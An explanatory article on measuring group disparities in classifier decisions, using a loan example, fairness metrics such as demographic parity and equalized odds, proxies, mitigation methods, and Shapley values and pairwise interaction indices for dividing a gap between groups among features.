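# Explaining group disparities in classifier decisions with Shapley values and pairwise interactions

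## Group disparities, proxies and the Shapley value

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into classes. Lenders, employers and courts use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail, and these models can favour one group of people over another even when nobody designed them to. Explaining such a disparity means finding out how much of it comes from each of the model's input features. A common tool for this is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the features. Related measures called pairwise interaction indices show how much of an effect arises only when two features act together. Researchers use these tools on ordinary models and on models that developers have altered to make their decisions more equal.

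### A loan classifier and two groups

A bank might use a model to decide on personal loans. For each applicant, the model receives features such as income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. From these it computes a score between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the chance that the applicant will repay. The bank then makes a yes-or-no decision by approving everyone whose score reaches a set threshold, say 0.5.

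The applicants belong to two groups defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race for which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bars creditors from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age (*Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*).

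*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) works through an invented case with 60 applicants in an orange group and 40 in a blue group. The example assumes knowledge of whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real bank never has.

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 28 | 8 |
| Would repay, refused | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, approved | 8 | 4 |
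| Would default, refused | 12 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members who would repay. It is 0.67 in the orange group (40 of 60) and 0.50 in the blue group (20 of 40). $A$ denotes an applicant's group, $Y=1$ means the applicant would repay, and $\hat Y=1$ means the applicant is approved.

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$$

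The bank approves 36 of 60 orange applicants (0.60) and 12 of 40 blue ones (0.30), so it misses demographic parity by 0.30. From here on, "gap" means this difference unless otherwise stated. Some practitioners compare the two rates as a ratio instead. The four-fifths rule from US employment law treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as a general convention in fairness research. The blue group's rate is 50% of the orange group's.

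Demographic parity takes no account of who would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections on that ground. A bank could select carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass, so long as the percentages matched. And where base rates differ, a model that predicted every repayment correctly would fail. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like, repayers with repayers and defaulters with defaulters:

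$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=1)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

For $y=1$ the formula requires equal true positive rates, but in the example they are 28/40 = 0.70 and 8/20 = 0.40. For $y=0$ it requires equal false positive rates, but they are 8/20 = 0.40 and 4/20 = 0.20, so the bank fails both conditions. (The text of *Fairness Metrics* swaps the two false positive rates; the order here follows from the counts.) A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

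Predictive parity turns the condition around and looks at the approved applicants. Among them, the share who repay should be the same in both groups:

$$P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A=0)=P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,A=1)$$

This share, the positive predictive value, is 28/36 = 0.78 for the orange group and 8/12 = 0.67 for the blue group, so the bank fails this criterion too.

When base rates differ, the three criteria generally cannot all hold. In any group, the positive predictive value equals the true positive rate times the base rate, divided by the approval rate. So if two groups have the same approval rate and true positive rate, the group with the higher base rate has the higher positive predictive value.

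Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that a score satisfying predictive parity cannot have equal error rates across groups when their base rates differ. She used the result to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score of a defendant's risk of reoffending. In the data from Broward County, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The score satisfied predictive parity at the usual cut-offs, and its critics were right that its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. However, the proof concerns exact equality. Bell and Bynum (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that if a small margin of error is allowed, many models come close to equal error rates and equal positive predictive values at once, even with a moderate difference in base rates.

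The gap in decisions between two groups can also differ greatly in size from the gap in scores. Suppose every orange applicant scores 0.55 and every blue applicant scores 0.45. The average scores differ by 0.10, but with a threshold of 0.5 the bank approves every orange applicant and no blue applicants. Höltgen and Oliver (2025) make the general point in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. If a score is calibrated in both groups, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 repay, the difference in average scores equals the difference in base rates. The gap in decisions depends instead on the share of each group that scores above the threshold, and it can exceed the difference in base rates.

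### Proxies

Deleting the protected attribute from the model's inputs often narrows the gap between groups but rarely closes it, because other features carry information about the attribute. A feature or combination of features that carries this information is called a proxy. *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives postcodes as a proxy for race and résumé keywords as a proxy for gender.

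Many features that are each weak proxies can together reveal a person's group. If a feature's average differs by a fifth of a standard deviation between two equally large groups, and the feature otherwise follows the same bell curve in both, the best guess of a person's group from that feature alone is right about 54% of the time. With 100 independent features of this kind, the best guess is right about 84% of the time. *Classification* gives the real example of browsing histories, where a long list of website visits reveals a lot about a person's gender even though each visit reveals little. If a model that used the protected attribute is retrained on such data without it, the new model tends to reconstruct the attribute from the remaining features and may compute nearly the same function as the old one.

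To measure the effect of deleting the protected attribute, Höltgen and Oliver trained pairs of models, one with the attribute and one without, on US census data and Swiss records of job seekers. Deletion cut the gap between groups by roughly 15 to 80% and reduced accuracy by less than 1%. In a further test, they imitated an Austrian system that sorts unemployed people by their prospects and withholds costly training from those with the poorest. A model built from decision trees put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that lowest class when it had access to gender, and 6.1% and 4.5% when it did not. The difference fell from 4.4 percentage points to 1.6. Deletion is therefore worth trying, but it did not close the gap, and Höltgen and Oliver warn against treating it as sufficient.

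Any disparity that remains after the protected attribute is deleted must come through proxies. The model then computes its decisions from the other features, and approval rates would be equal if those features had the same joint distribution in both groups. A proxy can still be legitimate. Income, for example, may differ between men and women and also bear directly on whether a borrower can repay. Deleting every proxy is also seldom practical, according to the course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, partly because developers cannot foresee all the combinations of features through which a model might approximate the attribute.

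### Methods for reducing a gap

Developers can intervene in the data, in the training or in the output. The term "mitigated model" covers the result in each case.

Reweighing changes the data by giving each training example the weight $P(A=a)\,P(Y=y)/P(A=a,Y=y)$, which makes group and outcome statistically independent in the weighted data. In the loan example, the weights are 1.2 for blue repayers, 0.8 for blue defaulters, 0.9 for orange repayers and 1.2 for orange defaulters, so both groups have a weighted base rate of 0.60.

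Other methods act during training. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint, such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Their exponentiated gradient method repeatedly trains a model, measures how far it violates the constraint, raises the penalty on the violation and reweights the examples for the next round. The resulting classifier picks one of these models at random for each decision, so an applicant on whom the models disagree may be accepted on one draw and rejected on the next. The method does not need the protected attribute when it makes decisions. It cannot enforce predictive parity, because that criterion conditions on the classifier's own decisions.

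In adversarial training, developers train a second model to predict the protected attribute from the first model's output. They then adjust the first model so that it still predicts repayment well while the second model's predictions get worse.

Threshold adjustment leaves the trained model and its scores unchanged and adjusts the threshold for each group. The bank in the example could reach demographic parity by lowering the blue group's threshold until it approved 24 of the 40. Hardt and colleagues show that equalized odds may require partly random thresholds. The bank must know each applicant's group to apply the right threshold, and a common objection is that this openly uses the protected attribute.

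### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set $N$ of $n$ players and a value function $v$, which gives each subset $S$ of the players a number: the total that the members of $S$ would achieve without the others. The game-theoretic problem is how to divide the full total $v(N)$. A natural measure of player $i$'s part is the marginal contribution $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$, the change when $i$ joins the players in $S$. But this depends on who is already there. Shapley's solution is to let the players join one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order:

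$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Suppose the loan model has two features, income and debt, and we want to explain one applicant's score of 0.80. With neither feature known, the expected score is the average over all applicants, 0.50. With only income known it is 0.60, and with only debt known it is 0.55. If income is revealed first, it adds 0.10 and debt then adds 0.20. If debt is revealed first, it adds 0.05 and income then adds 0.25. The Shapley value of income is the average of 0.10 and 0.25, which is 0.175, and that of debt is the average of 0.20 and 0.05, which is 0.125. The two values sum to 0.30, the difference between this applicant's score and the average.

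Separately, the two features add 0.10 and 0.05. The other 0.15 appears only when both are known, and the Shapley value splits it evenly between them. Interaction indices show that half of the total was joint, which can't be seen from the two Shapley values alone.

Four axioms characterize the rule:

- Efficiency. The shares add up to the total: $\sum_i \phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry. Two players who add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them receive equal shares.
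- Null player. A player who adds nothing to any subset receives zero.
- Linearity. If a game is the sum of two games, each player's share is the sum of the shares in the two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies every share by it.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four, a result that *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) restates for explanations of models. The empty set usually has the value zero in game theory, but for a model its value is a baseline, such as the 0.50 above. The shares divide the difference between the full set's value and that baseline.

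The value function can use group approval rates and error rates instead of one applicant's score, as in *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026). The Shapley value can then divide a gap between groups among the features. The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation, since the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, from 1,024 for 10 features to more than a million for 20.

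In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko became the first to propose using Shapley values to explain model predictions, according to *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for computing these values. SHAP, a later family of methods and a software library of the same name, made the practice common.

### Two ways to remove a feature

The axioms determine how to divide a total once $v$ is fixed, but not how to choose $v$, and that choice is awkward for a trained model. The bank's model needs a value for every input, so it cannot be run directly on income alone. The usual solution is to fill in the missing features with many plausible values and average the resulting scores. The two main approaches differ in which values count as plausible.

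Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the applicant, $x_S$ the features treated as known and $X_{\bar S}$ the rest. Marginal removal draws the rest from their overall distribution, whatever the known features are. Conditional removal draws them from their distribution among people who share the known features:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

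The two agree if the features are independent, but otherwise they can give different answers about the same model. Suppose a model takes income and sex as inputs but bases its score on income alone, giving 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one. Half of the applicants are men, and 80% of the men and 20% of the women have a high income. The applicant is a man with a high income.

| Known features | Expected score, marginal removal | Expected score, conditional removal |
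|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sex | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under marginal removal, income receives 0.50 and sex receives zero. Under conditional removal, income receives 0.35 and sex receives 0.15, even though changing the entry for sex never changes the score. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the difference with a two-feature case of the same form.

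Supporters of marginal removal value it because it gives zero credit to a feature that the model does not use. However, it also evaluates the model on people who could not exist. Drawing age and years of employment separately will produce some 20-year-olds with 25 years in their current job, and no training data supports the model's output for them. The *shapr* paper warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. Conditional removal avoids impossible people, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the conditional distributions are hard to estimate and that credit spreads to correlated features that the model may not use.

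The right removal rule depends on the question. Marginal removal shows which inputs the model's formula depends on, while conditional removal shows which features are informative about its output. Conditional removal can therefore give a share to a protected attribute that acts only through a proxy.

Fragkathoulas and colleagues describe another approach, in which the analyst trains a separate model on each subset of features and compares the models' predictions. This needs no invented values, but it requires one model per subset, and the bank never used most of those models to decide on anyone's loan.

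## How Shapley values divide a gap between groups among features

The Shapley values computed so far explain one applicant's score. To explain a gap between two groups, an analyst has to divide the gap among the features in the same way. Two methods published in 2020 do this. One averages the individual Shapley values within each group and compares the averages, while the other defines a value function for the gap itself. The two methods give identical numbers if the analyst uses the same output scale and removal rule for both.

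### The two methods of 2020

Scott Lundberg, one of the creators of SHAP, described the averaging method in a short workshop paper, and SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, an article in the library's documentation, sets out the procedure. The analyst computes the SHAP values of every applicant, averages them within each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's, feature by feature. Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the SHAP value of feature $i$ for applicant $x$, and let $A=0$ stand for the orange group and $A=1$ for the blue group. The contribution of feature $i$ to the gap is then

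$$\Phi_i=E[\phi_i(X)\mid A=0]-E[\phi_i(X)\mid A=1]$$

If the groups are ordered so that the gap is positive, a positive contribution widens the gap and a negative one offsets part of it. The method compares only averages, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, so it does not detect other differences between the groups' SHAP values.

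Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, start from the gap. They multiply each applicant's score $f(x)$ by a factor that depends on the applicant's group $a$:

$$g_a(x)=f(x)\cdot\frac{(-1)^a}{p(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the share of all applicants who belong to group $a$. With 60 orange and 40 blue applicants, the factor is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for orange applicants and −1/0.4, or −2.5, for blue ones. The average of $g$ over all 100 applicants is the average orange score minus the average blue score, because dividing by $p(a)$ cancels the effect of group size. The value function is the expected value of $g$ when only the features in $S$ are known:

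$$v_g(S)=E\bigl[g_a(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The factor always uses the applicant's true group, even when the protected attribute is a model input that random draws have replaced. Begley and colleagues compute Shapley values from $v_g$ for each applicant and average them over all applicants. They attach little meaning to the individual values, since a gap is a property of groups.

A third proposal from the same year, by Bowen and Ungar (2020), generalizes SHAP to several kinds of question, including why a model's predictions differ between groups.

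### Why they agree, and why nothing is left over

For a single applicant, the factor $c_a=(-1)^a/p(a)$ is a constant. It does not depend on which features are known, so it can be moved outside the expectation:

$$v_g(S)=c_a\,v_f(S)\quad\text{for every } S$$

where $v_f$ is the ordinary value function for the applicant's score. By the linearity axiom, the applicant's Shapley value for feature $i$ under $v_g$ is therefore $c_a\,\phi_i(x)$. Averaging over all applicants, one group at a time, gives

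$$p(0)\cdot\frac{1}{p(0)}\,E[\phi_i(X)\mid A=0]-p(1)\cdot\frac{1}{p(1)}\,E[\phi_i(X)\mid A=1]=\Phi_i$$

This is Lundberg's difference of group means.

The efficiency axiom then shows that the contributions add up to the gap. Each applicant's SHAP values sum to $f(x)-b$, where $b$ is the baseline. The baseline is the same for everyone, so it disappears when one group's average is subtracted from the other's:

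$$\sum_i\Phi_i=E[f(X)\mid A=0]-E[f(X)\mid A=1]$$

Both groups need the same baseline for the feature contributions to sum to the gap. If an analyst explained orange applicants relative to the average orange score and blue applicants relative to the average blue score, the SHAP values would total zero on average in each group. The contributions would then sum to zero however large the gap was.

The output scale can also change the result. The SHAP article explains the log-odds of a score $p$, $\ln\bigl(p/(1-p)\bigr)$, whereas Begley and colleagues explain the probability itself. SHAP offers both for XGBoost, a widely used program for building decision-tree models. The choice of scale can even change which group has the higher average. If every orange applicant scores 0.80, while half of the blue applicants score 0.99 and half score 0.50, the orange group has the higher average probability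 (0.80 against 0.745) but the lower average log-odds (1.39 against 2.30).

Neither scale gives the gap in decisions. Begley and colleagues' contributions add up to the gap in approval rates only if the bank approves each applicant at random, with probability equal to the score. A bank that uses a fixed threshold can replace $f$ with the decision itself, 1 for approval and 0 for denial. The derivation holds for any $f$, so the contributions then add up exactly to the gap in approval rates.

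The choice of removal rule changes how the gap is divided among features but not its total size. In the earlier example of a model that bases its score on income alone, the gap between men and women is 0.60. Marginal removal attributes all of it to income and none to sex, while conditional removal attributes 0.30 to each. Begley and colleagues present their method with marginal removal because it is more common, but they regard conditional removal as more natural.

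### An additive example

Suppose the bank's model looks at three yes-or-no features and computes

$$f(x)=0.5\,x_1+0.3\,x_2+0.2\,x_3$$

where $x_1$ records a steady job, $x_2$ home ownership and $x_3$ an existing account with the bank. Under marginal removal, the SHAP value of a feature in such a model is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. Across all 100 applicants, 52% have a steady job, so the job feature adds $0.5\times(1-0.52)=0.24$ for an applicant who has one and subtracts 0.26 for an applicant who does not.

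| Feature | Weight | Share of orange group | Share of blue group | Mean SHAP value, orange | Mean SHAP value, blue | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.040 | −0.060 | 0.10 |
| Home ownership | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.048 | −0.072 | 0.12 |
| Existing account | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.016 | 0.024 | −0.04 |
| Total | | | | 0.072 | −0.108 | 0.18 |

The average score is 0.57 in the orange group and 0.39 in the blue group, which confirms the gap of 0.18. Each contribution is the feature's weight times the difference between the two groups' rates. Home ownership has a smaller weight than a steady job but contributes more, because the groups differ twice as much in home ownership. Existing accounts are more common in the blue group, which reduces the gap by 0.04. If the bank stopped using that feature, the gap would grow to 0.22.

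The group means in the table depend on the baseline, but in an additive model the difference between them does not. If the baseline is an applicant with none of the three features, a steady job adds an average of 0.30 in the orange group and 0.20 in the blue group, so the difference is still 0.10.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues argue for reporting the group means because two features can contribute equally to the gap but affect the groups differently. In their example, income raises acceptance rates for both men and women, but more for men, so reducing its role would narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. Marital status might instead raise the rate for men and lower it for women, so reducing its role would help women. A policymaker who did not want to harm women would therefore prefer to act on marital status. Because the signs of the group means can change with the baseline, an analyst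 who draws this distinction has to state the baseline used.

### Equalized odds and other measures

The value function needs only small changes for equalized odds. Begley and colleagues divide people by their actual outcome $y$ and use group shares within each outcome:

$$g_{a,y}(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{f_y(x)}{P(A=0\mid y)} & \text{if } a=0\\[2ex]-\dfrac{f_y(x)}{P(A\neq 0\mid y)} & \text{if } a\neq 0\end{cases}$$

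Here $f_y(x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the outcome $y$, so $f_1=f$ and $f_0=1-f$. The Shapley values are then averaged over only the people with that outcome. By the same argument as before, the contributions equal differences in mean SHAP values, computed among repayers for $y=1$ and among defaulters for $y=0$.

In the bank's original data, 40 of the 60 repayers are orange, so the factors for $y=1$ are 1.5 and −3. With the bank's decisions as $f$, the contributions sum to the gap in true positive rates, $0.70-0.40=0.30$. The defaulters are evenly divided between the groups, so the factors for $y=0$ are 2 and −2. Those contributions sum to the gap in true negative rates, $0.60-0.80=-0.20$, which is negative because the bank correctly refuses a smaller share of orange defaulters. Equal opportunity needs only the list of contributions for repayers, but equalized odds needs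 both lists, and a feature that widens one gap may narrow the other.

Another variant covers what Begley and colleagues call conditional demographic parity. Some characteristics, such as income in a loan decision, may be acceptable grounds for treating people differently. The analyst then compares the groups only among people with the same income and gets one list of contributions for each income level. This approach does not cover predictive parity, which conditions on the model's own decisions.

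The agreement between the two methods also depends on measuring the gap as a signed difference of averages. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) had earlier measured how much the gap in approval rates changes when random draws replace an input. On census income data, marital status influenced the gap between the sexes more than sex did. The paper used the absolute difference in approval rates rather than their ratio, because the ratio is unstable when few people are approved.

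Using the absolute gap can distort the features' contributions. In the additive example, removing the job and home features leaves a gap of −0.04, which counts as +0.04 in absolute value. If the Shapley value divides the absolute gap, the contributions become 0.087, 0.107 and −0.013. They still sum to 0.18, but they no longer equal each feature's weight times the difference in rates between the groups, even though the model is additive.

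Datta and colleagues also doubt that measures of influence should have to be linear. They see no good reason why multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant should multiply each input's influence by the same constant. They instead derive the Shapley value from monotonicity, which requires that an input's share not fall if the input adds at least as much to every set as before. Their objection to linearity has little force for a signed gap, however, because multiplying the gap by 100 only converts it into percentage points, and the contributions should be converted in the same way.

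Averages can also match when the groups' scores are clearly different. If every orange applicant scores 0.5, while half of the blue applicants score 0.2 and half score 0.8, both groups average 0.5. *Model-agnostic bias mitigation methods with regressor distribution control for Wasserstein-based fairness metrics* (2021) replaces the difference of averages with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In this example, the distance is 0.3. Shapley values can divide this distance among features, but the resulting values no longer have a simple link to individual SHAP values.

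### The older decomposition in economics

Social scientists were dividing gaps between groups long before machine learning. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for differences between rates in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version based on regression in 1973. Economists still use it to study pay gaps between men and women. The analyst fits a separate linear regression to each group, with intercepts $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ and slopes $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$. If $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the groups' average characteristics, the gap in the outcome $Y$ is

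$$E[Y\mid A=0]-E[Y\mid A=1]=\underbrace{(\mu_0-\mu_1)^\top\beta_0}_{\text{explained}}+\underbrace{\mu_1^\top(\beta_0-\beta_1)+(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)}_{\text{unexplained}}$$

In a study of wages, the explained part of the gap comes from differences in characteristics such as experience, and the unexplained part from differences in how much the groups are paid for the same characteristics.

A classifier applies one formula to everyone, so in the additive example both groups have the same slopes and intercepts. The unexplained part is therefore zero, and each feature's explained part, its weight times the difference in group averages, equals its Shapley contribution. If the model also used the protected attribute as an input, the points it added for group membership would appear as that attribute's contribution, and in separate regressions for the two groups they would appear as a difference between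 the intercepts.

"Explained" here has only an arithmetical meaning. A model that learned from biased decisions may give home ownership far more weight than its relation to repayment justifies, and the whole effect will still count as explained. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* that Shapley values divide the output of one fitted model. They do not separate differences in people's characteristics from differences in how those characteristics relate to the real outcome.

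The economic method has its own weakness, which is that its results depend on the choice of reference group. The formula above weights the difference in characteristics by group 0's slopes, but group 1's slopes are equally valid and generally give different numbers. Quintero and colleagues show that even the sign can change in a study of deaths among intensive care patients. Among patients with moderately raised heart rates, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men. Differences in the patients' condition at admission explained 2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men, although the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

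Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one component changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model. At least one of the two conflicting estimates was significant at the 5% level in 2 subsets with linear regression and in 19 with TabPFN. Using a more flexible model therefore does not prevent reversals, but the counts are poor evidence of how often they happen in other data, because 100 of the subsets were random samples from the same 3,429 patients.

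The Shapley solution is to average the two estimates, which would give 0.7 points for the heart-rate subset. Quintero and colleagues object that a small average can come from two small estimates that agree or two large ones that conflict, so they recommend reporting both estimates.

Dividing the gap of a single classifier avoids the choice between two sets of slopes, but when features interact, the analyst must make a similar choice of background data. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 only to applicants who have both a steady job and a home. In the orange group 80% have a job and 60% have a home, in the blue group 40% and 20% do, and the two features are independent within each group. The gap in average score is $0.48-0.08=0.40$. If marginal removal uses all applicants as the background, the job contributes 0.16 and the home 0.24. If it uses a single reference applicant who has neither,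 each contributes 0.20. An analyst should therefore report the background data together with the contributions.

### Features that matter more in one group

A feature can affect one group's scores much more than the other's without widening the gap between their average scores. Suppose two equally large groups have the same average income. Everyone in the orange group earns exactly that average. Half of the blue group earns enough above it to raise their scores by 0.20, and the other half earns enough below it to lower their scores by 0.20. Income has a large effect on every blue applicant's score and none on any orange applicant's, but it contributes nothing to the gap because the effects within the blue group cancel out. A feature can also affect both groups equally strongly and still contribute to the gap. If it adds 0.10 to every orange score and subtracts 0.10 from every blue score,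 it contributes 0.20.

Here too, the attributions depend on the output scale. If the bank in the income example set its threshold slightly above the average score, it would approve half of the blue applicants and none of the orange ones, and income would account for a large gap in decisions.

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, directly study differences in a feature's importance. They use an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork in which degree subject predicts talent in two groups, but in different ways. Bright students tend to study finance in the majority group and mathematics in a small minority group. A model that looks for finance students will find most of the bright students overall but miss those in the minority.

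Their measure, feature importance disparity, is the absolute difference between a feature's importance in a subgroup and its importance in the whole dataset. The version that uses averages is

$$\text{AVG-FID}(j,g)=\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{x\in g}F'_j(x)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}F'_j(x)\right|$$

where $F'_j(x)$ is the importance of feature $j$ for person $x$, $|g|$ is the size of the subgroup and $n$ is the size of the dataset. Importance can come from SHAP or from another method of explanation.

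If $F'$ is the ordinary signed SHAP value and the data contain only two groups, this measure equals the absolute contribution to the gap times the other group's share of the population. For a steady job in the additive example, the disparity for the orange group is 0.04, which is 0.4 times 0.10. So a measure called importance may reflect the direction of a feature's effect. To test whether a feature has stronger effects in one group, an analyst should average the absolute SHAP values instead. In the income example, that average is 0.20 for the blue group and zero for the orange group.

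The measure is most useful when nobody has decided in advance which groups to compare. Chang and colleagues search over subgroups defined by combinations of protected attributes, and a person can partly belong to a subgroup. In the COMPAS data, the number of prior offences was much more important for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training data. Despite this large disparity in importance, the model's accuracy for this subgroup was only about 1% lower than overall, and its false positive rate was only about 1% higher.

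The differences were larger in other subgroups. In a subgroup defined mainly by Asian American defendants, the share of people predicted to reoffend was 37 percentage points above the overall share, and in one defined mainly by Native American defendants it was 16 points below. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a high value as a reason to investigate the data and state that it does not guarantee a fairness gap.

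### Value functions that need no trained model

The methods above require an analyst to run the model on altered inputs, which an outside auditor often cannot do. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) presents a method that uses only the predictions the model has already made. For each set of features, its value function averages the predictions for people in the data who resemble a given person on those features, so it never uses invented people. Like conditional removal, the method can assign a share to race even when race was not an input.

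The method has been applied to COMPAS, whose formula is a trade secret. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) explains that linearity lets an analyst add up the Shapley values over any set of defendants, such as all Black women. Linearity also means that the values for a prediction error equal the values for the actual outcome minus those for the prediction.

Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2024), in *A preprocessing Shapley value-based approach to detect relevant and disparity prone features*, do without predictions as well. Their method uses only the features and the recorded outcomes, or labels, so a developer can apply it before training anything. For a set of features $S$, the value function is

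$$v(S)=\text{NOCCO}(X_S,y)$$

NOCCO measures statistical dependence. It builds one table of how similar each pair of people is on the features in $S$ and another of how similar their labels are, and measures how closely the two tables correspond. The result is 0 if the labels are independent of the features and rises towards 1 as the dependence strengthens. The empty set has the value 0, so the Shapley values sum to the dependence between the labels and all the features together.

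In a test on 3,000 artificial cases with five features, one feature had no effect on the label and received a Shapley value of almost zero. Two others were identical and received equal values, although the formula that generated the labels gave them different weights. Measuring the features one at a time would have credited each of these two with their entire shared effect.

These values measure how strongly each feature is related to the label. They do not divide a gap between men and women among income, hours and education. Pelegrina and colleagues suggest that a model is likely to treat groups differently if the sensitive feature that defines them has a high Shapley value. To check this, they trained neural networks and measured how much accuracy differed between the groups defined by each sensitive feature. The ranking of features by Shapley value matched the ranking by difference in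 accuracy almost perfectly on COMPAS (rank correlation of about 1) and closely on census income data (0.94).

The COMPAS comparison covered only three features (sex, age category and race), and two rankings of three features match by chance one time in six. The census comparison covered six features and is better evidence. Both comparisons concern differences in accuracy, but a model can be equally accurate for two groups and still approve them at very different rates.

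## How pairwise interaction indices show features acting together

A feature's Shapley contribution to a gap combines the feature's effect on its own with its effect in combination with other features. In the first loan example, 0.15 of the rise in the score appeared only when both income and debt were known. A pairwise interaction index recovers that 0.15, and the same calculation works for a gap between groups.

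### The Shapley interaction index

Take two features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ that contains neither. Their joint effect, beyond the sum of their separate effects, is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

This is the amount by which knowing $j$ changes the marginal contribution of $i$. For income and debt it is $0.80-0.60-0.55+0.50=0.15$. With more than two features, the result can depend on which others are already known, so the Shapley interaction index takes an average:

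$$I_{ij}(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(S)$$

The weights come from treating the pair as one player. The pair and the other $n-2$ features arrive in random order, and $S$ is the set that arrived before the pair.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) traces the version for pairs to Owen's 1972 work. According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), Grabisch extended it to larger sets in 1997, and he and Roubens published axioms for it in 1999. Three of the axioms adapt Shapley's: linearity, symmetry, and a rule that a feature which always adds the same amount interacts with nothing. The fourth, the recursive axiom, sets the interaction of $i$ and $j$ equal to the Shapley value of $i$ when $j$ is always present minus its Shapley value when $j$ is always absent. For income these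 values are 0.25 and 0.10, which again differ by 0.15. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) gives an equivalent form, in which the analyst merges the two features into one, takes its Shapley value, and subtracts the Shapley value that each feature has when the other is missing.

To tell whether two features are synergistic or redundant, an analyst has to compare the sign of their interaction with the signs of their separate effects. Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024), in *shapiq*, read a positive index as synergy and a negative one as redundancy, which works when both features raise the score. But suppose a past default and a high debt would each lower a score by 0.20, and the two together would also lower it by only 0.20. The features are redundant, but the index is $-0.20+0.20+0.20=+0.20$. Dhamdhere and colleagues compare the signs in this way for a model of Boston house prices. For houses with below-average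 predictions, they found negative separate effects and positive interactions, and concluded that most of the influential pairs were substitutes.

### Making the parts sum to the total

Shapley values already sum to the full total, so adding the interaction indices to them counts the joint effects twice. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, solve this by taking each feature's share of the interactions out of its Shapley value. They call the results SHAP interaction values. Each feature receives half of every interaction it takes part in, and its main effect is the remainder:

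$$m_i=\phi_i-\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}I_{ij}$$

*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents these numbers as a matrix, with main effects on the diagonal and half-interactions elsewhere. Each row sums to one feature's Shapley value, and the whole matrix sums to the total. In the loan example, income has a main effect of 0.10 and a half-interaction of 0.075, which add up to its Shapley value of 0.175.

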